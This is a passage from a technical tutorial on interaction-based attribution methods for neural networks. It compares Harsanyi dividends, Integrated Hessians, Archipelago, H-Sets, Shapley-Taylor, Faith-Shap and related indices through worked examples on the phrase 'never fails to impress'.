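v(T) = I_OR(∅) + Σ I_OR(S), summed over every S that shares a variable with T,

and Li and Zhang prove that only one formula does so. It sets I_OR(∅) = v(∅), and for any other group

I_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(N without L), summed over every L ⊆ S.

This formula starts from the full input and masks members of the group, while the dividend starts from the masked input and unmasks them. For a single variable, I_OR is the occlusion score. For a pair, it is the negative of the four-output difference computed with all other variables kept, so I_OR for "never" and "fails" is −8.

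Now take three variables and an output that is 1 when any of them is present and 0 otherwise. Written with AND effects, that output is

a + b + c − ab − ac − bc + abc.

Suppose an output is 1 when at least one of three variables is present and 0 otherwise. Describing it takes seven Harsanyi dividends: +1 for each single variable, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple. Adding the dividends of every group whose variables are all present gives 1 with one variable, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 with two, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 with three. A single OR interaction describes the same output. With ten variables, the description takes 1,023 dividends or one OR interaction. Conversely, an output that requires all three variables takes one dividend (an AND interaction) or seven OR interactions.

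Li and Zhang therefore use both AND and OR effects. They split the output table into two parts, v = v_AND + v_OR, and compute AND effects from the first part and OR effects from the second. They search for the split that minimises the sum of the effects' absolute values. Every split reproduces the outputs exactly, so the search affects only the length of the list of effects.

The phrase shows what such a search can do. Its seven dividends have absolute values that add up to 18. The following mixture has only five terms, with a total of 12:

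3·OR(never, fails, impress) − 4·OR(never, fails) − impress + 2·AND(never, fails) + 2·AND(never, fails, impress).

For "never impress", the first three terms apply and give 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, as they should. No split has a total below 12. However, a six-term mixture has the same total:

2·OR(never, fails, impress) − 3·OR(never, fails) + 2·AND(never, fails) − AND(never, impress) − AND(fails, impress) + 3·AND(never, fails, impress).

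The first list gives "impress" a separate effect of −1 and the second gives it none. Both lists match the outputs exactly, so the outputs can't show which one describes the network, and neither can the criterion of smallest total. This ambiguity arises because allowing both types of effect makes about twice as many possible effects as outputs. Li and Zhang also shorten the list by allowing a small error in each output. They suggest a limit of 5% of |v(N) − v(∅)|, which is 0.1 for the phrase.

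### From differences to derivatives

If a function is smooth, its derivatives also show whether the effect of one variable depends on another. Differentiate the output with respect to a, then differentiate that slope with respect to b. For the phrase, this mixed second derivative is

∂²f/∂a∂b = 3 + 5c,

which is 3 when "impress" is masked and 8 when it is present, the same two numbers as before. The exact match occurs because f is linear in each word separately. For a general smooth function, the four-output difference equals the mixed derivative integrated over the whole rectangle between the baseline and the input, so the derivative at one corner may be unrepresentative. The table of second derivatives for all pairs is called the Hessian.

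*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) shows that the Hessian at a single input can miss a strong interaction. Its example is a network that computes XOR, so the output is high when exactly one of two features is on. The output is flat around all four combinations of on and off, so the Hessian there is zero, although the features interact strongly in between. Integrated Gradients also misses the interaction, because it gives each feature a score of 0 when both are on, the same as when both are off.

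Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies Integrated Gradients twice. The Integrated Gradients score of variable i is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much variable j contributed to it. For i ≠ j this gives

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(xⱼ − xⱼ′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ.

When i = j, the formula has a second term, the double integral of the ordinary slope multiplied by xᵢ − xᵢ′. The scores form a square table in which row i adds up to the Integrated Gradients score of variable i and the whole table adds up to f(x) − f(x′). For the XOR network with both features on, the entries are 5.48 on the diagonal and −5.48 off it, and they add up to 0, the correct total.

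Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the adjectives interacted positively. As in "boring and disappointing", the positive interactions correct for double counting, since each extra negative adjective adds less than the one before.

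They also applied Integrated Hessians to a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The presence of venetoclax was the most important feature, but its effect varied between samples. The method attributed some of this variation to a negative interaction with artemisinin. They then checked this interaction against external data.

### ReLU networks need smoothing

Most of these calculations fail on an ordinary ReLU network. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. The small ReLU network that reproduced the phrase's eight outputs contains every interaction in the table, but its Hessian at a typical point is all zeros.

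Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU after training with the smooth function SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)). Its second derivative is a bump around z = 0 with total area 1, so the interaction is spread over a region that sampled points can land in. A larger β brings the function closer to ReLU but makes the bump narrower. For a one-layer network, they prove an upper bound on the number of points needed, which grows with β². In practice, they needed fewer than 300 points, often around 50.

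Smoothing makes the derivatives usable, but the scores still depend on what the network computes between the baseline and the input. For example, 3ab and 3·ReLU(a + b − 1) have the same outputs at all four corners, so both have a dividend of 3. Integrated Hessians assigns 1.5 to the pair (a, b) for 3ab, but only about 1.04 for the ReLU version in the limit of a very sharp SoftPlus.

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) applies the inclusion–exclusion formula at partly unmasked inputs as well as at the corners, to show how the interaction changes between them. The resulting surface for 3ab rises from the start as both variables increase, while the surface for the ReLU version stays at zero until a + b exceeds 1. Both surfaces reach 3 at the far corner, the only point that the dividend uses.

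### Half of a pure interaction on single variables

The figure of 1.5 for 3ab deserves a closer look, because neither variable has any effect alone and the pair should get all 3. Set a = b = 1 with a baseline of zero. The mixed derivative is 3 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so Γ_ab = Γ_ba = 3/4. For the diagonal entry Γ_aa, the second derivative ∂²f/∂a² is 0, but the slope ∂f/∂a = 3b equals 3αβ along the path, and its double integral is also 3/4. The same goes for Γ_bb. The table is

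| | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| b | 3/4 | 3/4 |

so half of a pure interaction lands on single variables.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the general rule for any product of powers. For a product of three different variables, each single variable gets 1/9 and each pair gets 2/9. Under this rule, "never" gets an individual score of −0.44, although its effect alone is −1. The pair "never" and "impress" gets −0.39, although its dividend is −3. Part of the gap for the pair is unavoidable, because a table of pairs has to include the three-word effect somewhere, and interaction indices differ in where they put it. But the error for "never" alone is avoidable. *Distributing Synergy Functions* proposes an augmented version that assigns the effects of single variables and pairs directly, and uses Integrated Hessians only for products of three or more variables.

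Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call it leakage when a method assigns part of an interaction to a single variable. In their example, f = x₁ + x₁x₂², x₂ has no effect unless x₁ is present. Integrated Hessians still gives 4/9 of the interaction term to x₂ alone and only 4/9 to the pair. They argue that this happens because the second round of Integrated Gradients, when measuring how much x₂ contributed to its own score, also moves x₁ from its baseline to its actual value.

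The experiments by Janizek and colleagues would probably not have revealed this. They trained a network on simulated data with 20 pairwise interactions, removed interactions in the order that each method ranked them, retrained the network and measured how fast the error grew. Integrated Hessians did better than all the heuristic methods and as well as two much slower Shapley-based indices. But if every interaction is a simple product and loses half its size, the ranking stays correct even though the sizes are wrong.

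The loss is larger at higher orders. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* applies Integrated Gradients three times to get scores for triples. In its test, the output was 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈ plus noise, and the third-order scores of a smooth model fitted to 500 samples recovered the expected interaction structure. However, each application to a product of three variables divides the credit by 3, so three applications spread the credit evenly over 27 ordered triples of indices. Only six of those triples contain three different variables, so 22% of a pure three-way effect appears as a three-way score.

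Baniecki and colleagues keep variable i fully present and treat its attribution score as the output of a new set function over the other variables. The Shapley value of j in that function, called a meta-attribution, measures how much j changes the score of i. The individual effect of i is its score when all the other variables are masked.

For 3ab, the Shapley score of a is 0 with b masked and 3/2 with b present. The whole 3/2 therefore counts as the influence of b on a, and the diagonal entry for a is 0. In the phrase, the Shapley value of "never" was 2/3. Meta-attributions split this into −1 for the word alone, +7/3 from the presence of "fails" and −2/3 from the presence of "impress", which explains much better why "never" has a positive score.

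The approach works with any attribution method that can run on masked inputs, including LRP variants for transformers. Two variables can also influence each other unequally. In the Gemma 3 language model, for instance, the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while removing "pulmonary" would have raised the score of "embolism". Baniecki and colleagues describe their language-model results as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, and say that a rigorous comparison would also need faithfulness measurements.

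Stronger evidence for meta-attributions comes from models that match text to images. One test combined four labelled images in a grid and measured how much of each explanation linked an object word to the correct image. With four object words, meta-attributions raised the score of one method on the CLIP model from 0.25, which is chance, to 0.84. The original method was bound to do badly because it gives each patch only one score, so it can't link different words to different images. Two existing methods that score pairs got 0.79 and 0.86, so meta-attributions performed about as well as they did.

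### Archipelago

With 500 input variables there are 124,750 pairs, and measuring even one pair in every possible context would take an impractically large number of runs. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, use only two contexts. The detector in their Archipelago framework computes the four-output difference once with all other variables kept and once with all of them masked, then squares the two results and averages them.

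The differences for "never" and "fails" were 8 and 3, so their interaction strength is (64 + 9)/2 = 36.5. The other two pairs each have differences of 2 and −3, which give a strength of 6.5. Squaring removes the sign, so these numbers indicate that words interact but not in which direction.

Many pairs share the same outputs. For 20 variables the detector needs 422 runs, against the 1,048,576 outputs in the full table.

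Archipelago then merges pairs that share a variable into larger sets. Tsang and colleagues justify this by noting that whenever a large group interacts in their sense, every smaller group inside it does too, so merging pairs can't split a true group. But merging can also create a group that has no joint interaction. For example, the function ab + bc has no three-way interaction, but its two pairs merge into {a, b, c}. On real inputs, a chain of weak pairs could join nearly all the variables, so the researchers kept only the three or five strongest pairs for their illustrations.

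Using two contexts also assumes that no important effect appears only in mixed ones. An effect that appears only when three particular words are kept and three others are masked would score zero for every pair. Tsang and colleagues argue that such effects are unlikely, because a meaningless placeholder shouldn't combine with real words in any special way. They tested the assumption on BERT and an image classifier by adding random contexts one at a time. The list of strongest pairs changed a lot between the first context and the second, but stabilised quickly from the third onwards.

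The tests also included four functions of 40 variables with known interactions. Archipelago scored a perfect AUC of 1.0 on all four. AUC here is the chance that an interacting pair ranks above a non-interacting one, so guessing scores 0.5. Competing methods did well on the first function, which contained ordinary products, but mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.56 on the other three.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because it shows only that Archipelago's detector works when its assumption is true. The three hard functions contain effects that need as many as 20 variables to take particular values at once. A random mask satisfies a 20-variable condition about once in a million tries, so methods that sample random contexts almost never detect such an effect. Archipelago directly tests the two contexts where the effects in these functions appear.

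Archipelago measures the size of the effect with a different quantity, v(S) − v(∅), which is the total change in the output when the group is unmasked. The pair "never" and "impress" gets −2 by this measure, while its dividend is −3. Tsang and colleagues object to using interaction scores as explanations because "bad" and "awful" can have a positive interaction score in a very negative review. Janizek and colleagues reply that a group's total effect is not an interaction and shouldn't be compared with one.

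The total is useful for finding how negative a phrase is, and the difference for finding whether its words depend on each other. The choice between them also affects benchmark results. When Tsang and colleagues compared extreme scores on BERT with human ratings of phrases, the correlation was 0.836 for their totals and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. The raters had judged the sentiment of whole phrases, so a method that measures only the difference was unlikely to match their ratings.

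### H-Sets

Archipelago divides an image into large segments, since comparing all pairs of pixels would take too many runs. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hessian to work with individual pixels. An existing segmentation model first divides the image into regions. Within a region, the method starts a set with the pixel that has the highest Integrated Gradients score, computes that pixel's row of the Hessian and adds the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold. It then repeats the search from the new pixels until the set reaches a limit, usually 2,000 features. The explanation consists of five such sets.

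The threshold accepts only large positive entries, at least as printed in the main text and the algorithm. Two parts of an object that can substitute for each other have a negative mixed derivative, like the pair in a + b − ab, so the search wouldn't join them directly. The search also uses the Hessian at the input itself. Mehrotra and colleagues don't use those values as scores because they vanish where the output is saturated, but the XOR network shows that saturation can also prevent an interaction from being detected.

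H-Sets scores a set of variables by drawing random subsets of it. For each subset, it measures the slope of the output in that subset's direction and averages the slope's absolute value along the path from the baseline. The score is the sum of these averages. Mehrotra and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but the printed formula lacks the dividend's alternating signs. It therefore measures how strongly the output responds to the set in general, including the effects of individual variables.

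The absolute values also undermine some of the claimed mathematical properties. The supplement to *H-Sets* offers a proof that the scores are linear, which would mean that the score of a sum equals the sum of the scores. But the functions a and −a each get a positive score, while their sum, which is always 0, gets a score of 0.

In its main experiments, *H-Sets* replaced the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the classifier's performance fell. The method did best of six on all eight combinations of four networks and two image datasets. Its advantage over plain Integrated Gradients was small on the bird photographs (0.65 against 0.61 for one network) and larger on most of the general images. In a table in the supplement, however, DeepLIFT, which scores only single variables, beat H-Sets on two networks, with 0.43 against 0.34 on one of them. H-Sets also took between 16 and 46 seconds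 per image, compared with less than 0.3 for Integrated Gradients.

It's not clear how much of the improvement comes from interactions. Mehrotra and colleagues raised the Hessian threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 on one network, and it made almost no difference. Starting from random pixels instead of those with high Integrated Gradients scores made a large difference, and H-Sets then did worse than plain Integrated Gradients on three of the four bird networks. A method can also score well on the test by finding important pixels, whether or not it groups them correctly.

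## Why do interaction indices give different numbers for the same model?

The Harsanyi dividends reproduce a network's outputs on masked inputs exactly, but an input with n variables has 2ⁿ − 1 of them, or 1,048,575 for a 20-word sentence. Most readers would rather have scores for the 20 words and their 190 pairs.

The simplest way to get such a list is to keep the dividends of orders one and two and drop the rest. For "never fails to impress", this drops only the +5 for all three words, and the six remaining effects still predict seven of the eight outputs exactly. But they predict −3 instead of 2 for the full phrase, which is the input that needed explaining.

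An interaction index avoids this by adding part of each dropped dividend to the scores of smaller groups. The user first chooses the size of the largest group that can have a score, which is called the order of the explanation. The documentation for shapiq, which computes several of these indices, describes this choice as a trade-off between insight and readability. The scores below are for order two, except where a formula uses a different order.

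### One equation, two unknowns

The four properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value extend naturally to groups of variables. Linearity stays the same. Symmetry requires interchangeable variables to have equal scores, both alone and in combinations. The dummy property gives 0 to a variable that never changes the output and to every group that contains it. Efficiency requires the scores for all individual variables and pairs to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

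With one score per variable, these properties leave only one possible answer. With pairs, they leave many. Suppose three variables have a joint interaction of size 1 and no other effects. By symmetry, each variable gets the same score s and each pair gets the same score p, and efficiency requires

3s + 3p = 1.

Two solutions are s = 0, p = 1/3 and s = −1/6, p = 1/2. To get a unique index, researchers have to add a requirement, and some also give up efficiency. Once they fix the shares for groups of every size, linearity determines the scores for every set function.

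### The Shapley interaction index

The oldest of the indices discussed here comes from game theory. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) credits Michel Grabisch with extending it from pairs to larger groups in 1997, and Grabisch and Marc Roubens with its first axiomatic derivation in 1999. In terms of dividends, the score of a group S is

Σ I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), summed over every T ⊇ S.

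For a single variable, the Shapley interaction index equals the Shapley value. For a pair, it adds the pair's own dividend, half the dividend of every triple that contains the pair, a third of the dividend of every group of four that contains it, and so on. "Never" and "fails" have a dividend of 3 as a pair, and the triple has a dividend of 5, so the pair scores 3 + 5/2 = 5.5. Each of the other two pairs has a dividend of −3 and scores −3 + 5/2 = −0.5.

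The extra requirement is the recursive axiom. For a pair, the score must equal one variable's Shapley value when the other is always present, minus the first variable's Shapley value when the other is always masked. With "fails" present, adding "never" raises the output by 2 or 4, depending on whether "impress" is present, for an average change of 3. With "fails" masked, adding "never" lowers the output by 1 or 4, for an average change of −2.5. The pair's score is therefore 3 − (−2.5) = 5.5.

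The index lacks efficiency. The three word scores are Shapley values, which already add up to 2, and the pair scores add another 4.5. The triple's 5 is counted two and a half times, as 2.5 in each of the three pair scores and 1.67 in each of the three word scores. The excess grows with the number of inputs that interact. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows that when the output is a product of n variables and equals 1, the pair scores alone add up to n/2.

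### n-Shapley values

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, restore efficiency by keeping the top-order scores and correcting the lower ones. At order two, the score of variable i becomes

Shapley value of i − ½ × (sum of the Shapley interaction scores of all pairs containing i).

For "never", that is 2/3 − ½(5.5 − 0.5) = −1.83, and "fails" gets the same. For "impress", it is 2/3 − ½(−0.5 − 0.5) = 1.17. All six scores now add up to 2. For a general order k, the score of S is

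I(S) + Σ c(S, T) I(T), summed over every T ⊃ S with |T| > k,

where

c(S, T) = Σ C(m, j) Bⱼ / (m − j + 1), summed from j = 0 to k − |S|, with m = |T| − |S|.

The Bⱼ are the Bernoulli numbers, which start 1, −1/2, 1/6. The scores are the Shapley values at order one and the dividends when the order equals the number of variables.

At order two, each pair still receives half of the triple's 5. The pairs together receive 7.5, which is 2.5 too much, so the words receive −2.5 in total, or about −0.83 each. This over-allocation grows with the size of the group. For an interaction of value 1 among ten variables, the 45 pairs receive 5 in total and the ten variables receive −4 in total.

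The correction also breaks the recursive axiom, because the single-variable scores are no longer Shapley values. Bordt and von Luxburg construct the scores directly instead of deriving them from axioms.

### Shapley-Taylor: a truncated expansion

Dhamdhere and colleagues choose s = 0. Their extra requirement, the interaction distribution axiom, says that an interaction must not change the score of any smaller group below the chosen order k. The scores are

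- I(S), if S has fewer than k variables
- Σ I(T) / C(|T|, k), summed over every T ⊇ S, if S has exactly k.

Each word's score is its own dividend, giving −1, −1 and 2. Each pair also gets a third of the triple's dividend of 5, or 1.67, so the pair scores are 4.67, −1.33 and −1.33. The scores add up to 2, as they should.

The name comes from the Taylor series, which describes a function through its derivatives at one point. If the series stops early, a remainder term accounts exactly for what is missing. Here the starting point is the fully masked phrase, where the slopes of f are −1, −1 and 2. Stopping after the slopes leaves a remainder, which splits into one integral per pair:

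∫₀¹ 2(1 − t) × (mixed second derivative at a = b = c = t) dt.

For "never" and "fails", the mixed derivative is 3 + 5c, and the integral is 3 + 5/3 = 4.67.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that each pair score is also the sum of two meta-attributions. In the phrase, "never" and "fails" each contributed 7/3 to the other's Shapley value, and the sum is again 4.67.

### Faith-Shap: a weighted fit

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the scores as a predictor of the masked outputs and choose the ones that predict best. They minimise

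Σ μ(S) (v(S) − v̂(S))²,

where v̂(S) adds up the scores of the empty set and of all the words and pairs that lie inside S. The weights μ are the ones KernelSHAP uses, and the exact match they force on the empty and full masks guarantees efficiency.

For the three-variable interaction of size 1, the true output is 0 unless all three variables are present. The predictor gives s with one variable present. With two, it gives 2s + p, which equals s + 1/3 by the efficiency equation. These six masks have the same weight, so the best s minimises s² + (s + 1/3)². This gives s = −1/6 and p = 1/2.

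Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index obtained from such a weighted fit has all four properties. Their formula for general k is

I(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) × |S|/(k + |S|) × C(k, |S|) × Σ [C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|)] I(T),

summed over every T ⊃ S with |T| > k. For the phrase, the word scores are −1.83, −1.83 and 1.17, and the pair scores are 5.5, −0.5 and −0.5. These equal the n-Shapley values because the two methods divide a triple in the same way. They divide larger groups differently: a pair inside a group of four gets 1/3 of the dividend as an n-Shapley value and 3/10 under Faith-Shap.

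Faith-Shap's fit spreads the error over more masks than Shapley-Taylor does. Its prediction is off by 0.83 on each of the six partly masked phrases, while Shapley-Taylor's is exact when one word is present and off by 1.67 when two are. Over all eight masks, R² is 0.78 for Faith-Shap, 0.56 for Shapley-Taylor, and −0.32 for dropping the triple.

### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index averages a pair's four-output difference over all the ways of masking the other variables, with equal weight on each. The score of S is

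Σ I(T) / 2^(|T| − |S|), summed over every T ⊇ S.

The pairs again score 5.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and each word scores 1/4, the same as in the equal-weight LIME fit. This match is expected because these scores are solutions of an ordinary least-squares problem, as Marichal and Mathonet (2010) describe in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*.

The Banzhaf index satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. This means that if two variables are merged into one, the merged variable's score is the sum of the original two. For example, "never fails" as a single variable has a Banzhaf score of 1/2, and the two words separately score 1/4 each. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the two words' separate Shapley values add up to 4/3. 2-efficiency could be useful for text, where the choice between words and tokens is partly arbitrary.

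Tsai and colleagues also define Faith-Banzhaf, the order-two fit with equal weights on all masks. Its R² over all masks is 0.83 for the phrase, the highest possible for an order-two fit, but it predicts 1.375 for the full phrase instead of 2.

### Where the triple's 5 goes

| Index | never | fails | impress | never, fails | never, impress | fails, impress | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
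| Dividends, triple dropped | −1 | −1 | 2 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| n-Shapley | −1.83 | −1.83 | 1.17 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | −1 | 2 | 4.67 | −1.33 | −1.33 | 2 |
| Faith-Shap | −1.83 | −1.83 | 1.17 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 5.25 |

For each of the three indices whose scores add up to 2, a word's own score plus half the scores of the pairs containing it equals its Shapley value, 2/3. These indices differ only in how much of that 2/3 they assign to the word alone.

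The next table gives the general rule at order two. For an interacting group of t variables, with t at least 3, it lists the fraction of the group's dividend that each member and each pair receives.

| Index | Each variable | Each pair | Extra requirement | Property it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) | Recursive axiom | Efficiency |
| n-Shapley | 1/t − 1/2 | 1/(t − 1) | Pair scores match the Shapley interaction index | Recursive axiom |
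| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 2/(t(t − 1)) | Interaction distribution | Recursive axiom, best fit |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2)/(t(t + 1)) | 6/(t(t + 1)) | Best weighted fit | Recursive axiom, interaction distribution |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(t − 1) | 1/2^(t − 2) | Recursive axiom, 2-efficiency | Efficiency |

### The same difference in different contexts

The pair scores can also be computed without any dividends. The four-output difference for "never" and "fails" was 3 without "impress" and 8 with it, so if "impress" stays with probability x, the expected difference is 3 + 5x. Every index in the table averages this quantity over x, and they differ in which values of x they favour:

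- The Shapley interaction index, and n-Shapley values with it, weight all x from 0 to 1 equally.
- The Banzhaf index uses only x = 1/2.
- Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − x), which favours heavily masked inputs.
- Faith-Shap uses the weight 6x(1 − x), which favours inputs that are about half masked.

For a longer input, x is the probability of keeping each of the other variables. The average x is 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 1/2 for the other indices. With only one other variable, the expected difference is linear in x, so only the average x affects the result, which is why the other indices all give 5.5. With more variables, the expected difference can be nonlinear in x, and all the indices can give different numbers.

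None of these weightings is wrong. The word "interaction" doesn't specify how much of the sentence should be present while someone measures it.

### Arguments from invented games

Researchers often defend a proposed index with small set functions where the right answer seems obvious. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a majority vote of three, where the output is 1 if at least two variables are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 because a pair's difference is +1 with the third variable masked and −1 with it present. They find this unreasonable for a function that depends entirely on combinations. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0 and each variable 1/3, so the same objection applies to it.

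Dhamdhere and colleagues also consider x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where one would expect each variable to score 1. Shapley-Taylor does give 1. n-Shapley values subtract half of each variable's pair scores from its Shapley value, which gives 1 − c/6, a negative number when c is above 6. Dhamdhere and colleagues print 1 − c/3 for this result, but their own definition gives 1 − c/6. Faith-Shap also gives 1 − c/6.

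Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample to Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.2 through friction. A lone worker produces nothing. The full team also produces nothing, because its 55 pairs lose a total of 11, which cancels the workers' contributions. Shapley-Taylor therefore gives 0 to every worker and every pair, even though any team of two to ten produces something. Faith-Shap gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to define the function.

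This is a serious problem for Shapley-Taylor if the scores are supposed to describe teams of all sizes. But any order-two explanation of this game has to be wrong for some teams. Faith-Shap's scores, for example, imply that a lone worker produces 0.95, when the true figure is 0.

### A comparison on film reviews

Tsai and colleagues also compared the indices on BERT, a language model trained here to classify film reviews from their first two sentences. They masked a word by deleting it, and explained the predicted probability that the review was positive. In "I have Never forgot this movie", all three of the indices they compared ranked "Never" and "forgot" as the strongest pair, with these scores:

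- Faith-Shap: 0.818
- Shapley-Taylor: 1.077
- Shapley interaction index: 1.166

The three indices ranked the same pair strongest in four of the five printed reviews. In the fifth, Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor ranked "appalling waste" first, while the Shapley interaction index ranked "tried" and "watch" first.

The differences in size are harder to interpret. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap with a penalty that shrinks scores towards zero and estimated the other two indices by sampling random orders, so some of the difference may come from the estimation methods. Some of their Faith-Shap scores for the same pairs also differ between two tables with the same stated settings. "Only good" scores −0.375 in one table and −0.243 in the other, and "headache" with "instead" scores 0.396 and 0.252. These differences are as large as many of those between indices.

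Tsai and colleagues found the single-word scores more informative under Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap gave "Never" −0.163 and "forgot" −0.254, so each word counts against the review on its own, but the pair counts strongly in its favor. The Shapley-Taylor score for a word is the prediction for a review containing only that word, minus the prediction for an empty review, and Tsai and colleagues call such scores trivial. Their comparison is qualitative and covers five reviews they selected, so it doesn't show that one index helps readers understand the model better than another.

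### Choosing an index

For finding pairs worth examining, the choice of index may matter little, at least when one pair is as dominant as "Never forgot". The Shapley interaction index and the Banzhaf index are adequate for this, as long as nobody adds their pair scores to their word scores. If the explanation has to predict outputs on masked inputs, Faith-Shap is the natural choice, and Faith-Banzhaf is even better if the scores don't have to add up to the exact total.

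Shapley-Taylor is useful for separating what a variable does on its own from what combinations add. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about a passage. Earlier work had examined which question words the network ignored. The pair scores showed which passage words the network matched with question words, such as "percent" in the passage with "percentage" in the question. To save computation, the researchers scored interactions only among words that Integrated Gradients ranked as influential. This filter could discard an interacting pair, as in the XOR network example.

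After choosing an index, one must still choose a baseline to fill in masked variables. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that the dispute over how to fill them in also applies to Shapley-Taylor scores.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the dividends when the model has no interactions above the chosen order. So if Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap differ by more than the estimation error, the model has interactions above that order, and the user can raise it. Comparing n-Shapley values with Faith-Shap is a weaker test at order two, because three-way interactions affect both in the same way.

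Raising the order works only if the outputs are precise enough. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single high-order interaction, using a baseline that averages over sampled data. With too few samples, the estimates contained lower-order effects that didn't exist. Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely with enough samples. They could detect a seven-way interaction but not measure its size precisely, even with a million samples.

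## What is lost when interactions are folded into single scores?

At order one, only single variables can have scores, so the effect of every combination has to end up in the score of some word. Few people designed their attribution methods with this in mind. All the same, Deng and colleagues prove that fourteen methods amount to rules for dividing up effects among variables. Each score has the form

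aᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ ψ(j) + Σ wᵢₛ J(S),

where ψ(j) is the effect that variable j has by itself, J(S) is the interaction effect of a group S of two or more variables, and the weights w are the shares that go to variable i. The methods differ in their weights. An earlier account of the framework, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), sorts its basic methods by whether they take interactions into account at all.

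### From a Taylor series to dividends

Deng and colleagues write the output as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers, that starts at the baseline b. Each term has the form

I(κ) = D / (κ₁! ⋯ κₙ!) × (x₁ − b₁)^κ₁ ⋯ (xₙ − bₙ)^κₙ.

Here κ is the list of exponents, and D is the derivative of the network at b, taken κ₁ times with respect to x₁, κ₂ times with respect to x₂ and so on. A variable belongs to a term if its exponent is above zero. ψ(j) is the sum of all the terms that contain only variable j, and J(S) is the sum of all the terms that contain exactly the variables in S.

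The central theorem is that J(S) equals the Harsanyi dividend I(S). Masking variable i sets xᵢ to bᵢ, which multiplies every term containing i by zero. The other terms don't change, because their derivatives are taken at the baseline rather than at the input. The output on a masked input is therefore the baseline output plus the effects J(S) of all groups S with no masked variables. Only the Harsanyi dividends satisfy this equation for every mask, so J(S) must equal I(S).

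The formula for "never fails to impress" is already a Taylor series around the fully masked phrase, with one term per group. Some other functions have several terms for the same group. For example, 2ab + a²b has two terms for the pair (a, b), which add up to a dividend of 3 at a = b = 1. The function 3ab has the same dividend there.

The dividends always exist because they need only the table of outputs, but the Taylor series needs a smooth function and can still fail to converge at the input. ReLU networks therefore have to be smoothed first. For example, the unit ReLU(a + b − 1) from the small network for the phrase can be smoothed by replacing ReLU with SoftPlus. The series around the masked phrase then converges at the full phrase only if β, the sharpness of SoftPlus, is below about 1.8. At that setting SoftPlus approximates ReLU poorly, since SoftPlus(0) is 0.39 rather than 0.

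*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* gives a similar two-step description from a more general starting point. It shows that an additive decomposition of the function, followed by a game-theoretic value or interaction index, completely defines any attribution method based on removing variables.

### How each method divides an interaction

The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the members of the group. If we unmask the words in a random order, the +5 for all three words enters the output when we unmask the last one. Each word is equally likely to be last, so its average share is 5/3. The score for "never" is therefore −1 + 3/2 − 3/2 + 5/3 = 2/3.

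Occlusion gives each member of a combination the whole dividend, because removing any one member eliminates the combination's effect. "Never" therefore gets −1 + 3 − 3 + 5 = 4.

The Banzhaf value, which is the Banzhaf interaction index of a single variable, gives each member of S the share I(S)/2^(|S| − 1). "Never" gets −1 + 3/2 − 3/2 + 5/4 = 1/4. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023) prove in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that the Shapley and Banzhaf shares stay the same for OR interactions. An OR effect enters the output when the first member arrives instead of the last, and every member is equally likely to be first.

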